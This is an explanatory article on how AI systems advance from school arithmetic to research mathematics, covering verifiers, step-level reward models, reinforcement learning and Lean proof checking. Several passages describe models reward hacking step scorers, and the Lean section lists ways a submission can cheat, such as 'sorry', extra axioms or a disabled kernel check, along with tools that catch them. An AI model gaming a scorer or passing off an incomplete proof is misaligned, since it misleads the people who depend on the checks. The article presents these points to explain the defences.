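# From School Arithmetic to Research Mathematics: What AI Systems Need Before a First Result Becomes a Useful Capability

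## What a school problem and a research problem ask for

Most AI systems that do mathematics today are built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes its answers by making these predictions one after another. Mathematics became a popular test for these models early on because, as Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, it demands exact step-by-step reasoning and a computer can check the result objectively. In 2021 the tests used school mathematics, and the models often failed them.

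By December 2026 the gap is far smaller. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that on 21 November two organisations behind Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, certified a proof of the hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had developed with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. Success is still uneven, however. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five leading models 68 open questions, with $300 to spend on each. The best model resolved two and the other four resolved none.

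### Three problems

GSM8K is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare systems. OpenAI released its 8,500 problems in 2021 and designed them so that a bright middle-school pupil could solve each in two to eight steps. In one of them, which Skuse reprints, Ali is the dean of a private school and teaches one class there, with room for 120 students. John is the dean of a public school with two classes, each with an eighth of the capacity of Ali's. The task is to find how many students the two schools can hold together.

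An eighth of 120 is 15, so John's two classes total 30. Adding Ali's 120 gives the answer, 150. The only trap is reading the eighth as applying to John's whole school rather than to each of his classes.

The second problem is the famous Problem 6 from the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the best school pupils from more than 100 countries have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts that several AI models solved five of the six problems set in July 2025. In the 1988 problem, a and b are positive whole numbers, and ab + 1 divides a² + b² without remainder. The task is to show that the quotient is always a perfect square. With a = 2 and b = 8 the quotient is 68/17 = 4, and with a = 3 and b = 27 it is 738/82 = 9. These examples make the claim plausible, but there are infinitely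 many pairs, so checking them one by one cannot prove it. The problem requires a proof, a chain of steps leading to the claim, where each step follows from earlier ones or from agreed starting points.

The usual solution starts by assuming that some quotient k is not a square. Among all pairs with that quotient, it takes the pair with the smallest sum and calls the larger number a and the smaller b. For fixed b and k, a is a root of the quadratic equation x² − kbx + b² − k = 0. A few lines of algebra show that the other root is also a positive whole number, and smaller than a. Replacing a with that root gives a pair with the same quotient and a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of the original pair.

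The research question concerns Sidon sets. A set of whole numbers is a Sidon set if every pair of its members has a different sum, including pairs made of the same member twice. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Equivalently, every pair of distinct members must have a different difference, which is easier to check by hand. MathWorld's *Sidon Set* gives the example 0, 1, 4, 9, 11, whose ten differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11.

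Write h(N) for the size of the largest Sidon set that fits among the numbers from 1 to N. For N = 7 it is 4. For large N it lies close to √N, and the open question is how close:

> Is it true that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C, which may depend on ε, such that h(N) never differs from √N by more than C·N^ε?

The question goes back to Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand such problems, and his colleague Turán. It is number 30 on the public list of Erdős's problems kept by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, and it carries a $1,000 prize. The claim that the answer is yes is a conjecture, which is a precise statement that some mathematicians believe but nobody has proved or disproved.

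Singer showed in 1938 that h(N) is at least about √N, meaning that h(N)/√N cannot stay below 1 by any fixed margin as N grows. An argument that Erdős and Turán published in 1941 gives an upper bound of √N + N^(1/4) + 1. The exponent 1/4 has not improved since, but the coefficient of N^(1/4) has. It stood at 1 for eighty years, then fell to 0.998 in 2021 and 0.98183 in 2025. In October 2026, Carter, O'Bryant and Tao (2026), in *On the diameter and distribution of Sidon sets*, proved the bound √N + 0.945·N^(1/4) + 0.447. For the numbers up to one million, the 1941 bound allows a Sidon set of at most 1,032 elements and the new one at most 1,030. Proving the conjecture would require an exponent arbitrarily close to zero, and according to MathWorld, the better coefficient leaves that question unresolved.

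Brute force also makes little progress. According to Carter and colleagues, the shortest possible Sidon sets are known exactly only up to 28 elements, and the case of 28 took tens of thousands of machines more than eight years. Even an exact answer for 29 or 290 elements would leave infinitely many cases unsolved.

### Where they differ

The school problem takes three steps to solve. The olympiad proof takes perhaps ten, depending on what counts as a step. The Sidon question has no known proof, so nobody can say how many steps it needs. Developers have equipped language models for longer solutions in two ways. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working before it answers. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a shell, a computer algebra system or a proof checker, so that it can try something, read the result and try again. Adamczewski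 and Bloom let their agents work for up to 72 hours on a problem, while an olympiad contestant has one afternoon for three problems. The agents' two successes took 15 and 16 hours.

The form of the answer also differs. The answer to the school problem is a single number, which a program can compare with a model's output using very little computation. Such easy scoring suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and the developer adjusts it towards the ones that score well. The olympiad problem already states the conclusion, so all the credit is for the argument leading to it, and that argument has to be checked. Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, contains a small program that can do this by accepting or rejecting each step. However, someone must first write the argument in Lean, and a model may have a correct idea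 but fail to express it in that language.

Some research questions do have an answer short enough to check quickly. Another problem on Bloom's list is whether the numbers left out of a Sidon set must contain an infinite arithmetic progression, an endless sequence with equal gaps such as 5, 8, 11, 14. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, showed that they need not by finding the set 1, 3, 8, 27, 124, ..., whose entries are (n + 1)! + n. These grow fast enough to make it a Sidon set. The set also meets every infinite progression. If a progression starts at a and has gap d, it contains the entry with n = a + d, because the factorial is then a multiple of d and the entry differs from a by a multiple of d. No single set of numbers could prove Problem 30, because it is about every N.

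Olympiad contestants also know that a solution exists, that it fits into the session and that it uses only school mathematics, so they can drop an approach that is getting long. With an open problem (a precisely stated question with no known solution in the literature), the claim may be false. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be the same distance apart. Bloom, who helped to verify the result, told The Indian Express (*AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*) that he, like most people, had expected a proof. Because a conjecture may be false, Adamczewski and Bloom accept either a proof or a disproof. They add that in principle neither may exist, if the axioms on which Lean rests do not decide the conjecture.

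A test problem is contaminated if its solution, or much of it, was in the model's training data, so a right answer may be recall. Testing on open problems rules out the most obvious form of contamination but not milder ones. The formula in the AlphaProof example above was new, but Bloom traces a simple construction that answers the same question to a 1975 paper, where it is implicit.

It is easy to underestimate how much one must learn to answer a short question. Anyone who can add can understand problem 30, but Singer's lower bound comes from finite projective planes, which are geometries with finitely many points in which any two lines meet, and the newest upper bound comes from integrals of carefully constructed functions. Carter and colleagues mention an annotated bibliography of Sidon sets with almost 200 works and a coming edition with over 400. The olympiad problem needs only divisibility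 and quadratic equations, which its contestants know, though they may not see that a quadratic equation is useful here. A language model may have an advantage over a specialist in breadth of reading. Bloom commented on the 1946 problem that mathematicians tend to have depth rather than breadth, so a technique from one field can have uses in another that everyone has missed.

School problems and research problems also differ in who picks the question. OpenAI had people write the GSM8K problems for testing, each with one clean answer. Olympiad organisers look for problems that a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours. Erdős and Turán wanted to know how large a Sidon set can be. But other people select even a question like theirs before it reaches an AI system. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom began his list in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which of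 Erdős's problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. For the test with Adamczewski, he went through 652 open problems and kept those he found most interesting and most difficult. An AI system that solves one of them did not choose it. Research-level mathematics means working on questions whose answers nobody knows, and it includes choosing the question and explaining the answer.

Once a pupil has the right answer, 150, nobody needs to understand it and the pupil moves on. An olympiad marker has to follow the argument once. Other mathematicians want to reuse parts of a research proof, and Ju and Dong (2026) argue in *AI for Mathematics* that a proof's true value lies in the insights and tools it offers the rest of the subject. Mathematicians still have to draw these out after Lean accepts the file. In a run with a larger budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the test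 above, also refuted a 1931 conjecture about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Its argument used a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in space), which he found more natural. He describes his write-ups of these solutions as placeholders until human experts prepare proper papers.

### From a first success to a useful capability

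A proof-of-concept result shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. For that result to become a capability with an impact, the system has to solve problems that nobody pre-selected for it, at a cost people can afford. The problems also have to matter, and others have to be able to build on the answers.

Pre-selecting problems can make a system look more capable than it is, which is easiest to see when someone reports the failures. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." He and three colleagues published a full count for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary procedure improves them. Out of 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known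 solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8, although the four had picked the problems themselves. Selection can also make a system look less capable. Bloom chose hard problems on purpose, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% probably understates how it would do on the questions that come up in an ordinary week of research, which is what a mathematician deciding whether to rely on it would want to know.

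Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each resolved conjecture costs roughly $10,000. They call this arguably modest for an important open problem, which seems fair. It would be too much for a routine lemma, but those should cost far less to prove. The cost per success means little unless we know what kind of problem was solved.

The questions also vary enormously. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress, partly because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them, and that could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. The 1946 distance problem, by contrast, had been the subject of numerous papers. Plenty of useful work lies in between. In 2025, Ernest Ryu, also then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from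 1983 always settles on the best value, which had been an open question for 42 years. He described the demand for a proof in Quanta Magazine: "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution."

It often becomes clear quickly whether others can build on an answer. Within a week of the distance result, human researchers had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July 2026 Alpöge published a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. The counterexample settled a more famous question, but the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, judged that it "tells us essentially nothing", because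 it is one formula among a vast number that a machine can search. On the Riemann hypothesis, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Carter and colleagues found the new Sidon bound after setting out to have AlphaEvolve improve an optimization problem from an earlier paper. Restating the problem to suit the system, and then working with it, led them to a new theoretical framework in which standard software could do the optimization. They wrote the final code themselves. The gain at one million is two elements, but the framework also covers a wider family of sets and gives bounds on how evenly the members of a dense Sidon set must spread out.

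## Getting hundreds of steps right in a row

One false step is enough to invalidate a proof, and a longer proof has more steps that could be false. A model can therefore do well on eight-step school problems and still be of little use for a five-hundred-step argument. Since 2021, researchers have worked on reducing the number of mistakes models make and on catching more of those that remain.

### How errors accumulate

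Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of whether it gets the other steps right. Then the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. At p = 0.98, it gets every step of an 8-step school problem right 85% of the time, and every step of a 500-step proof right about once in 24,000 attempts. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that under a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws it takes to roll a six. With a 2% error rate, the first error comes at step 50 on average.

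One remedy is a better model, but to have an even chance of getting all 500 steps right, it would have to make one mistake in about 720 steps instead of one in 50. Another is to add a checker. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the model redoes each rejected step until the checker accepts it. Each try then produces a correct step with probability 0.98 and an undetected wrong one with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. An accepted step is therefore wrong with probability 0.001/0.981, or about one in a thousand, and all 500 are right about 60% of the time.

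This requires little extra writing, because the model writes only about 510 steps to get its 500. With a perfect checker that checked only finished proofs, the model would have to write 24,000 proofs on average before one passed. A step checker that is too strict also does little harm. If it rejected one correct step in ten at random, the success rate would still be 57%, and the model would write about 570 steps.

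These assumptions don't hold for real proofs. For one thing, mistakes are not independent. If 2% of steps are wrong on average, the share of flawless 500-step proofs can be anything from 0, if every proof contains ten bad steps, to 98%, if the model misreads one problem in fifty and gets every step of that proof wrong but makes no other mistakes.

Most steps in a proof are routine, but a model may get the one hard step wrong every time it tries. Redoing a step helps correct occasional slips, but it doesn't help when the model cannot do the step. The checker accepts each wrong version with probability 5%, so after 14 tries it is more likely than not to have accepted one, and with unlimited tries it is certain to.

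Some errors are missing steps. In the olympiad proof above, a solver who forgot to show that the other root is positive could write only true sentences and still not have a proof. A checker that reads one line at a time would accept every sentence.

A wrong step need not be fatal, however, because a solver can notice it later and go back. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, that the language models of the time had no way to do this. Reasoning models can, but not reliably. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports that even reasoning models typically carry forward an arithmetic slip or unjustified step that appears early in their working.

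### Writing out the working and picking the best attempt

In one example from the GSM8K paper, a kennel has 3 German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and 2 bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms. The kennel needs 147 kilograms a week. A model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) worked out 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, and answered 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it left out the number of dogs at the start and never corrected the mistake.

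A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution first, but only 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to give just the final answer. Writing out the steps lets a model build on earlier results instead of having to fit the whole calculation into its first prediction. Researchers call this chain of thought, and *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as the dominant way to get mathematical reasoning from a language model.

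The paper's main contribution was a trained checker, called a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions, in only two passes so that its attempts stayed varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier, a separate model, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

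With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. They had also extrapolated that a model without a verifier would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had.

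The verifier had limits. Sampling more solutions improved results up to about 400 per problem and then made them worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The labels also counted a solution as correct if its reasoning was flawed but its answer happened to be right. A small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking thoroughly.

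These numbers are now out of date. Skuse reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K just over two years after its release. But researchers still sample many attempts and use a trained model to choose among them, and that model can still give a wrong attempt a high score.

### Feedback on each step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step, using ten versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. For each version, annotators read 200 GSM8K solutions that ended in the correct answer and looked for mistakes in the working.

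One version saw five worked examples and then learned by reinforcement from final answers alone. Even with a verifier picking the best of 96 attempts, 12.4% of its correct answers came from solutions with a wrong step. Another version learned from human-written solutions and then from human judgements of individual steps, which lowered that rate to 3.8%. Their final answers differed much less, with the first version getting 16.6% wrong and the second 12.9%. Checking only final answers would therefore have missed most of the difference between them.

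The percentages are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators must mark the error, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough. Surprisingly, a verifier trained only on final answers agreed better with the human judgements of steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Using it as the reward, instead of the final answer, reduced wrong steps to 5.5% without any step labels. The verifier probably learned to judge steps because bad working in school arithmetic seldom leads to the right number, so judging the working is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

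In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human step labels on about 75,000 solutions, some eighty times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps. It solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and did significantly better than a model trained on final answers. When MATH was released two years earlier, the best models scored about 5%. Skuse reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024, so MATH too no longer distinguishes the best systems.

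A process reward model can score a whole solution by multiplying its estimates for the individual steps, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* does. This is the formula pⁿ again, with a separate p for each step. One doubtful step lowers the score sharply, even if the rest look good. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but if one of them is at 0.5, the score drops to 0.46.

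Human labels are expensive, so later work generated labels automatically. Math-Shepherd grades a step by having a model continue the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sped this up with a divide-and-conquer search and collected over 1.5 million step labels. Because these labels still come from final answers, they measure whether a step leads to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is true. The method also does not apply to problems that have no final answer to check against.

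Process reward models have two further weaknesses. First, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a general language model prompted to criticise each step. GenPRM, described in *PRO-Step* (2026), works more like such a critic because it writes out a reason before judging a step. The second weakness is reward hacking, where a model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit systematic quirks of the scorer, which raises its scores without improving its reasoning.

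### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A simple program that compares an answer with the known one is much harder to fool, and the next big gain came from relying on it. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American exam for the strongest high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each problem. Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

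In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that reached a similar level. For R1-Zero, the first of two models, it trained a general language model without any human-written solutions. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how the project developed, describes a reward based on fixed rules. The rules checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its working and its answer in the required places, but they did not judge the working itself.

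The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right attempt a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it must already solve a problem occasionally to learn to solve it reliably.

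R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with majority voting, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the second model, R1, on a small amount of human-designed data and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 79.8% for R1, compared with 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3.

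The DeepSeek team considered step rewards and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts that they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a model which scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". When step labels succeeded in 2023, the scorer was only used to pick among finished solutions, so it had to rate just a few hundred or a few thousand of them. During reinforcement learning, the model in training keeps changing in whatever way raises its score, so it has far more opportunity to find the scorer's mistakes.

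A reward at the end also changes how errors accumulate, because a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it earns the same reward as a flawless one. Training can therefore reinforce rechecking, and a model that rechecks does not need to get every step right on the first try. This is probably a large part of why the scores rose so fast, although models still tend to carry early errors forward, which shows that they do not yet recheck consistently.

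### Why a right answer does not teach proof

When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, the lines divide it into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions for one, two, three and four points. A model that extends the doubling pattern to five points correctly answers 16, and it gets the same reward as a model that derived the number. That reward reinforces the first model's use of doubling, which fails at six points, where there are 31 regions.

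*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that language models often reach correct answers through fundamentally unsound reasoning, and argues that training on outcomes alone can encourage such shortcuts. A reward based on the final answer isn't available for proof problems such as the olympiad one, because they have no final answer for a program to compare.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, although such models had saturated the AIME within about a year. When asked to judge a proof, the models often accepted one with obvious logical flaws. Many problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. These models had no such gap for proofs in ordinary prose, because they checked proofs about as badly as they wrote them.

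### Training a model to mark proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is an attempt to create that gap. Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians marked a sample of the solutions, giving a mark s of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list the faults and give its own mark s′. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s| if its output followed the required format.

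The verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low mark and justifying it with faults that do not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, again on expert marks, to read the verifier's criticism and judge whether the faults are real and justify the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's criticism, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before.

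Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to reward a proof generator. At first, when the generator had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore included the self-assessment in the reward, giving a weight of 0.76 to the verifier's mark for the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the generator rates as perfect gets 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults gets 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The surest way for the generator to get a high reward is to find and fix the faults before submitting the proof.

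As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and its proofs took humans longer to mark. The team ran the verifier on each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier vote on every fault it reported. A proof received the lowest mark from any reading if enough of the readings that gave that mark survived the vote. It received a 1 if no reading found a genuine fault. Unclear cases were sent to human experts or dropped from the data. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its marks agreed well with expert judgement.

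The finished model can also revise its proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and reads each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best ones using the criticism, and continues for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 readings. Repeated readings can make up for a weak reader if the misses are independent. If a single reading finds a given flaw only 10% of the time, all 64 readings miss it about once in 850 cases. But the same model writes and reads the proofs, so a flaw it cannot detect would survive any number of readings.

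Marks from people outside this loop are therefore the best evidence. Mathematical experts marked the final proofs and judged them to be at gold-medal level for two olympiads. They gave 118 points out of 120 on the Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. The paper's claim that the model beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another 91 problems has weaker support, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the marking. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for the generator, but when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, so a reader knows where to look.

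Moving from competitions to research would require a different marking scheme. The verifier's instructions allow a proof to cite a result from a paper only if the proof also proves that result. This makes sense for an olympiad, where a citation could hide the whole difficulty, but research proofs routinely rely on published results. A verifier for research has to decide whether a cited theorem exists, is correct and has conditions that hold in the case at hand.

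Since then, some researchers have looked for more dependable labels than a model's opinion. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the gameability and opacity that automatic answer checks had removed. It favours exact checks by a program, which are possible only when the task has a suitable structure. *LeanPRM* (2026) combines the two approaches. Lean labels individual steps, and a model learns from those labels to judge proofs that it reads only in ordinary language. This avoids the cost of expert markers and gives the labels a firmer basis than another model's judgement. However, the resulting verifier is still a trained model and can accept a false step that Lean would reject.

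## Checking that a proof is correct

For most of history, the only way to check a proof was for another mathematician to read it. Journals still send proofs to referees, specialists who look for gaps, and a hard proof can take them years. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than the oranges in a greengrocer's pile. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* studied the proof for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

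### Referees, language models and Lean

The main drawback of refereeing is that it takes time from people who have little to spare. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. That makes between 78 and 117 reports, and the work must be repeated for every new system. The advantage is that the referees could judge novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But such judgements are subjective, and a tired or trusting reader may miss a false step that looks routine. Sometimes no suitable reader exists. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Peter Scholze wanted someone to confirm one of his proofs in 2020,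 but nobody else knew the field well enough. He turned to people who formalize mathematics, and after half a year they had confirmed it by computer.

A language model reads a proof in minutes and is cheap enough to run many times. DeepSeek had its model read each hard proof 64 times. A model can also comment on matters that no formal check covers. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, has AI reviewers judge every contribution to the Tau Ceti library against published criteria. But a model can miss a real flaw or report one that isn't there, and other people are left without a check they can rerun and rely on.

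Most of the work of checking a proof with Lean is formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into code. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when the library already contains every definition it needs. Language models have cut this time drastically. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the company's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Once the code exists, checking it takes only computing time, and anyone can repeat the check.

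### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem, which expresses the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) :
  2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

Between the name and `:=` is the statement that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) for all natural numbers a and b (0, 1, 2 and so on). The proof follows `:=`. It applies `Nat.mul_add`, the library's theorem that x(y + z) = xy + xz, to 2, a and b. This gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, and `.symm` swaps the two sides to match the statement.

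The code leaves a good deal unsaid, such as which kind of number the 2 is. A large program called the elaborator fills in these details and passes the result to the kernel, a much smaller program that does the checking. For this theorem the kernel's work comes down to four steps:

1. It looks up the statement of `Nat.mul_add`, whose own proof has already passed.
2. It confirms that 2, a and b are natural numbers and puts them in place of x, y and z, which gives 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b.
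3. It applies the rule that turns any equation x = y into y = x.
4. It compares the result with the statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

Without `.symm`, the comparison would fail and Lean would reject the proof, even though the statement is true. The kernel checks a very long proof the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A proof can cite earlier theorems, but the chain of citations ends in the rules of Lean's logic and in axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms. The axiom `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` allows a mathematician to treat related objects as equal, just as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any non-empty collection without specifying which one.

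An author can add further axioms, however, including the very theorem in question. Another way to leave out the proof is to write the word `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept the statement for now. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics contains this line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Lean compiles a proof that contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step, with only a warning. Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a proof is complete until someone checks the axioms it depends on, where `sorry` appears as `sorryAx`.

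There are subtler ways to cheat. Lean can run arbitrary code while it compiles a file, and that code might tamper with the result. One setting turns off the kernel's check. A submission could also redefine a word in the statement so that the claim becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these with Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted submission, and compiles each in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. It then checks that the two statements and every definition they depend on are identical, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Finally, it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

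The kernel itself could still contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. The usual safeguard is to check the proof with more than one kernel. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 7 / 2 is 3, and subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a true theorem about the wrong operation. A statement's conditions can also contradict each other. Lean would accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is larger than a million, because no prime is divisible by 4.

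Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. One of Erdős's problems, number 741 on Bloom's list, asks about the density of certain sets, roughly the share of the whole numbers they contain. This share may never settle down as one counts further, so mathematicians also use an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest such level. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. The kernel correctly accepted both proofs, but checking them could not show which of the three questions Erdős had asked.

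A person therefore has to read the statement, which is far less work than reading the proof because a statement is usually a few lines long, however long the proof is. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures. They took 50 of the statements from a public library and had an AI system write the other 18, each of which Bloom checked himself.

The reader also has to know which question a headline refers to. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, set it out as four statements, A to D. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's result covers C and D, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but not A and B, in which there is no such force. That paper also shows how little "verified in Lean" can convey. Each of its implications is a Lean theorem, but these theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers.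 The equations of fluid flow enter only through the theorems' hypotheses, as the paper acknowledges. Some of these hypotheses are classical facts from the literature, but another is the existence of what the paper calls a positive defect, which is the problem it poses.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most closely checked AI-assisted proof so far, released by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on 20 November 2026, concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number s larger than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ..., and it extends in exactly one natural way to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis states that these other zeros all have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the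 error is never much larger than √x.

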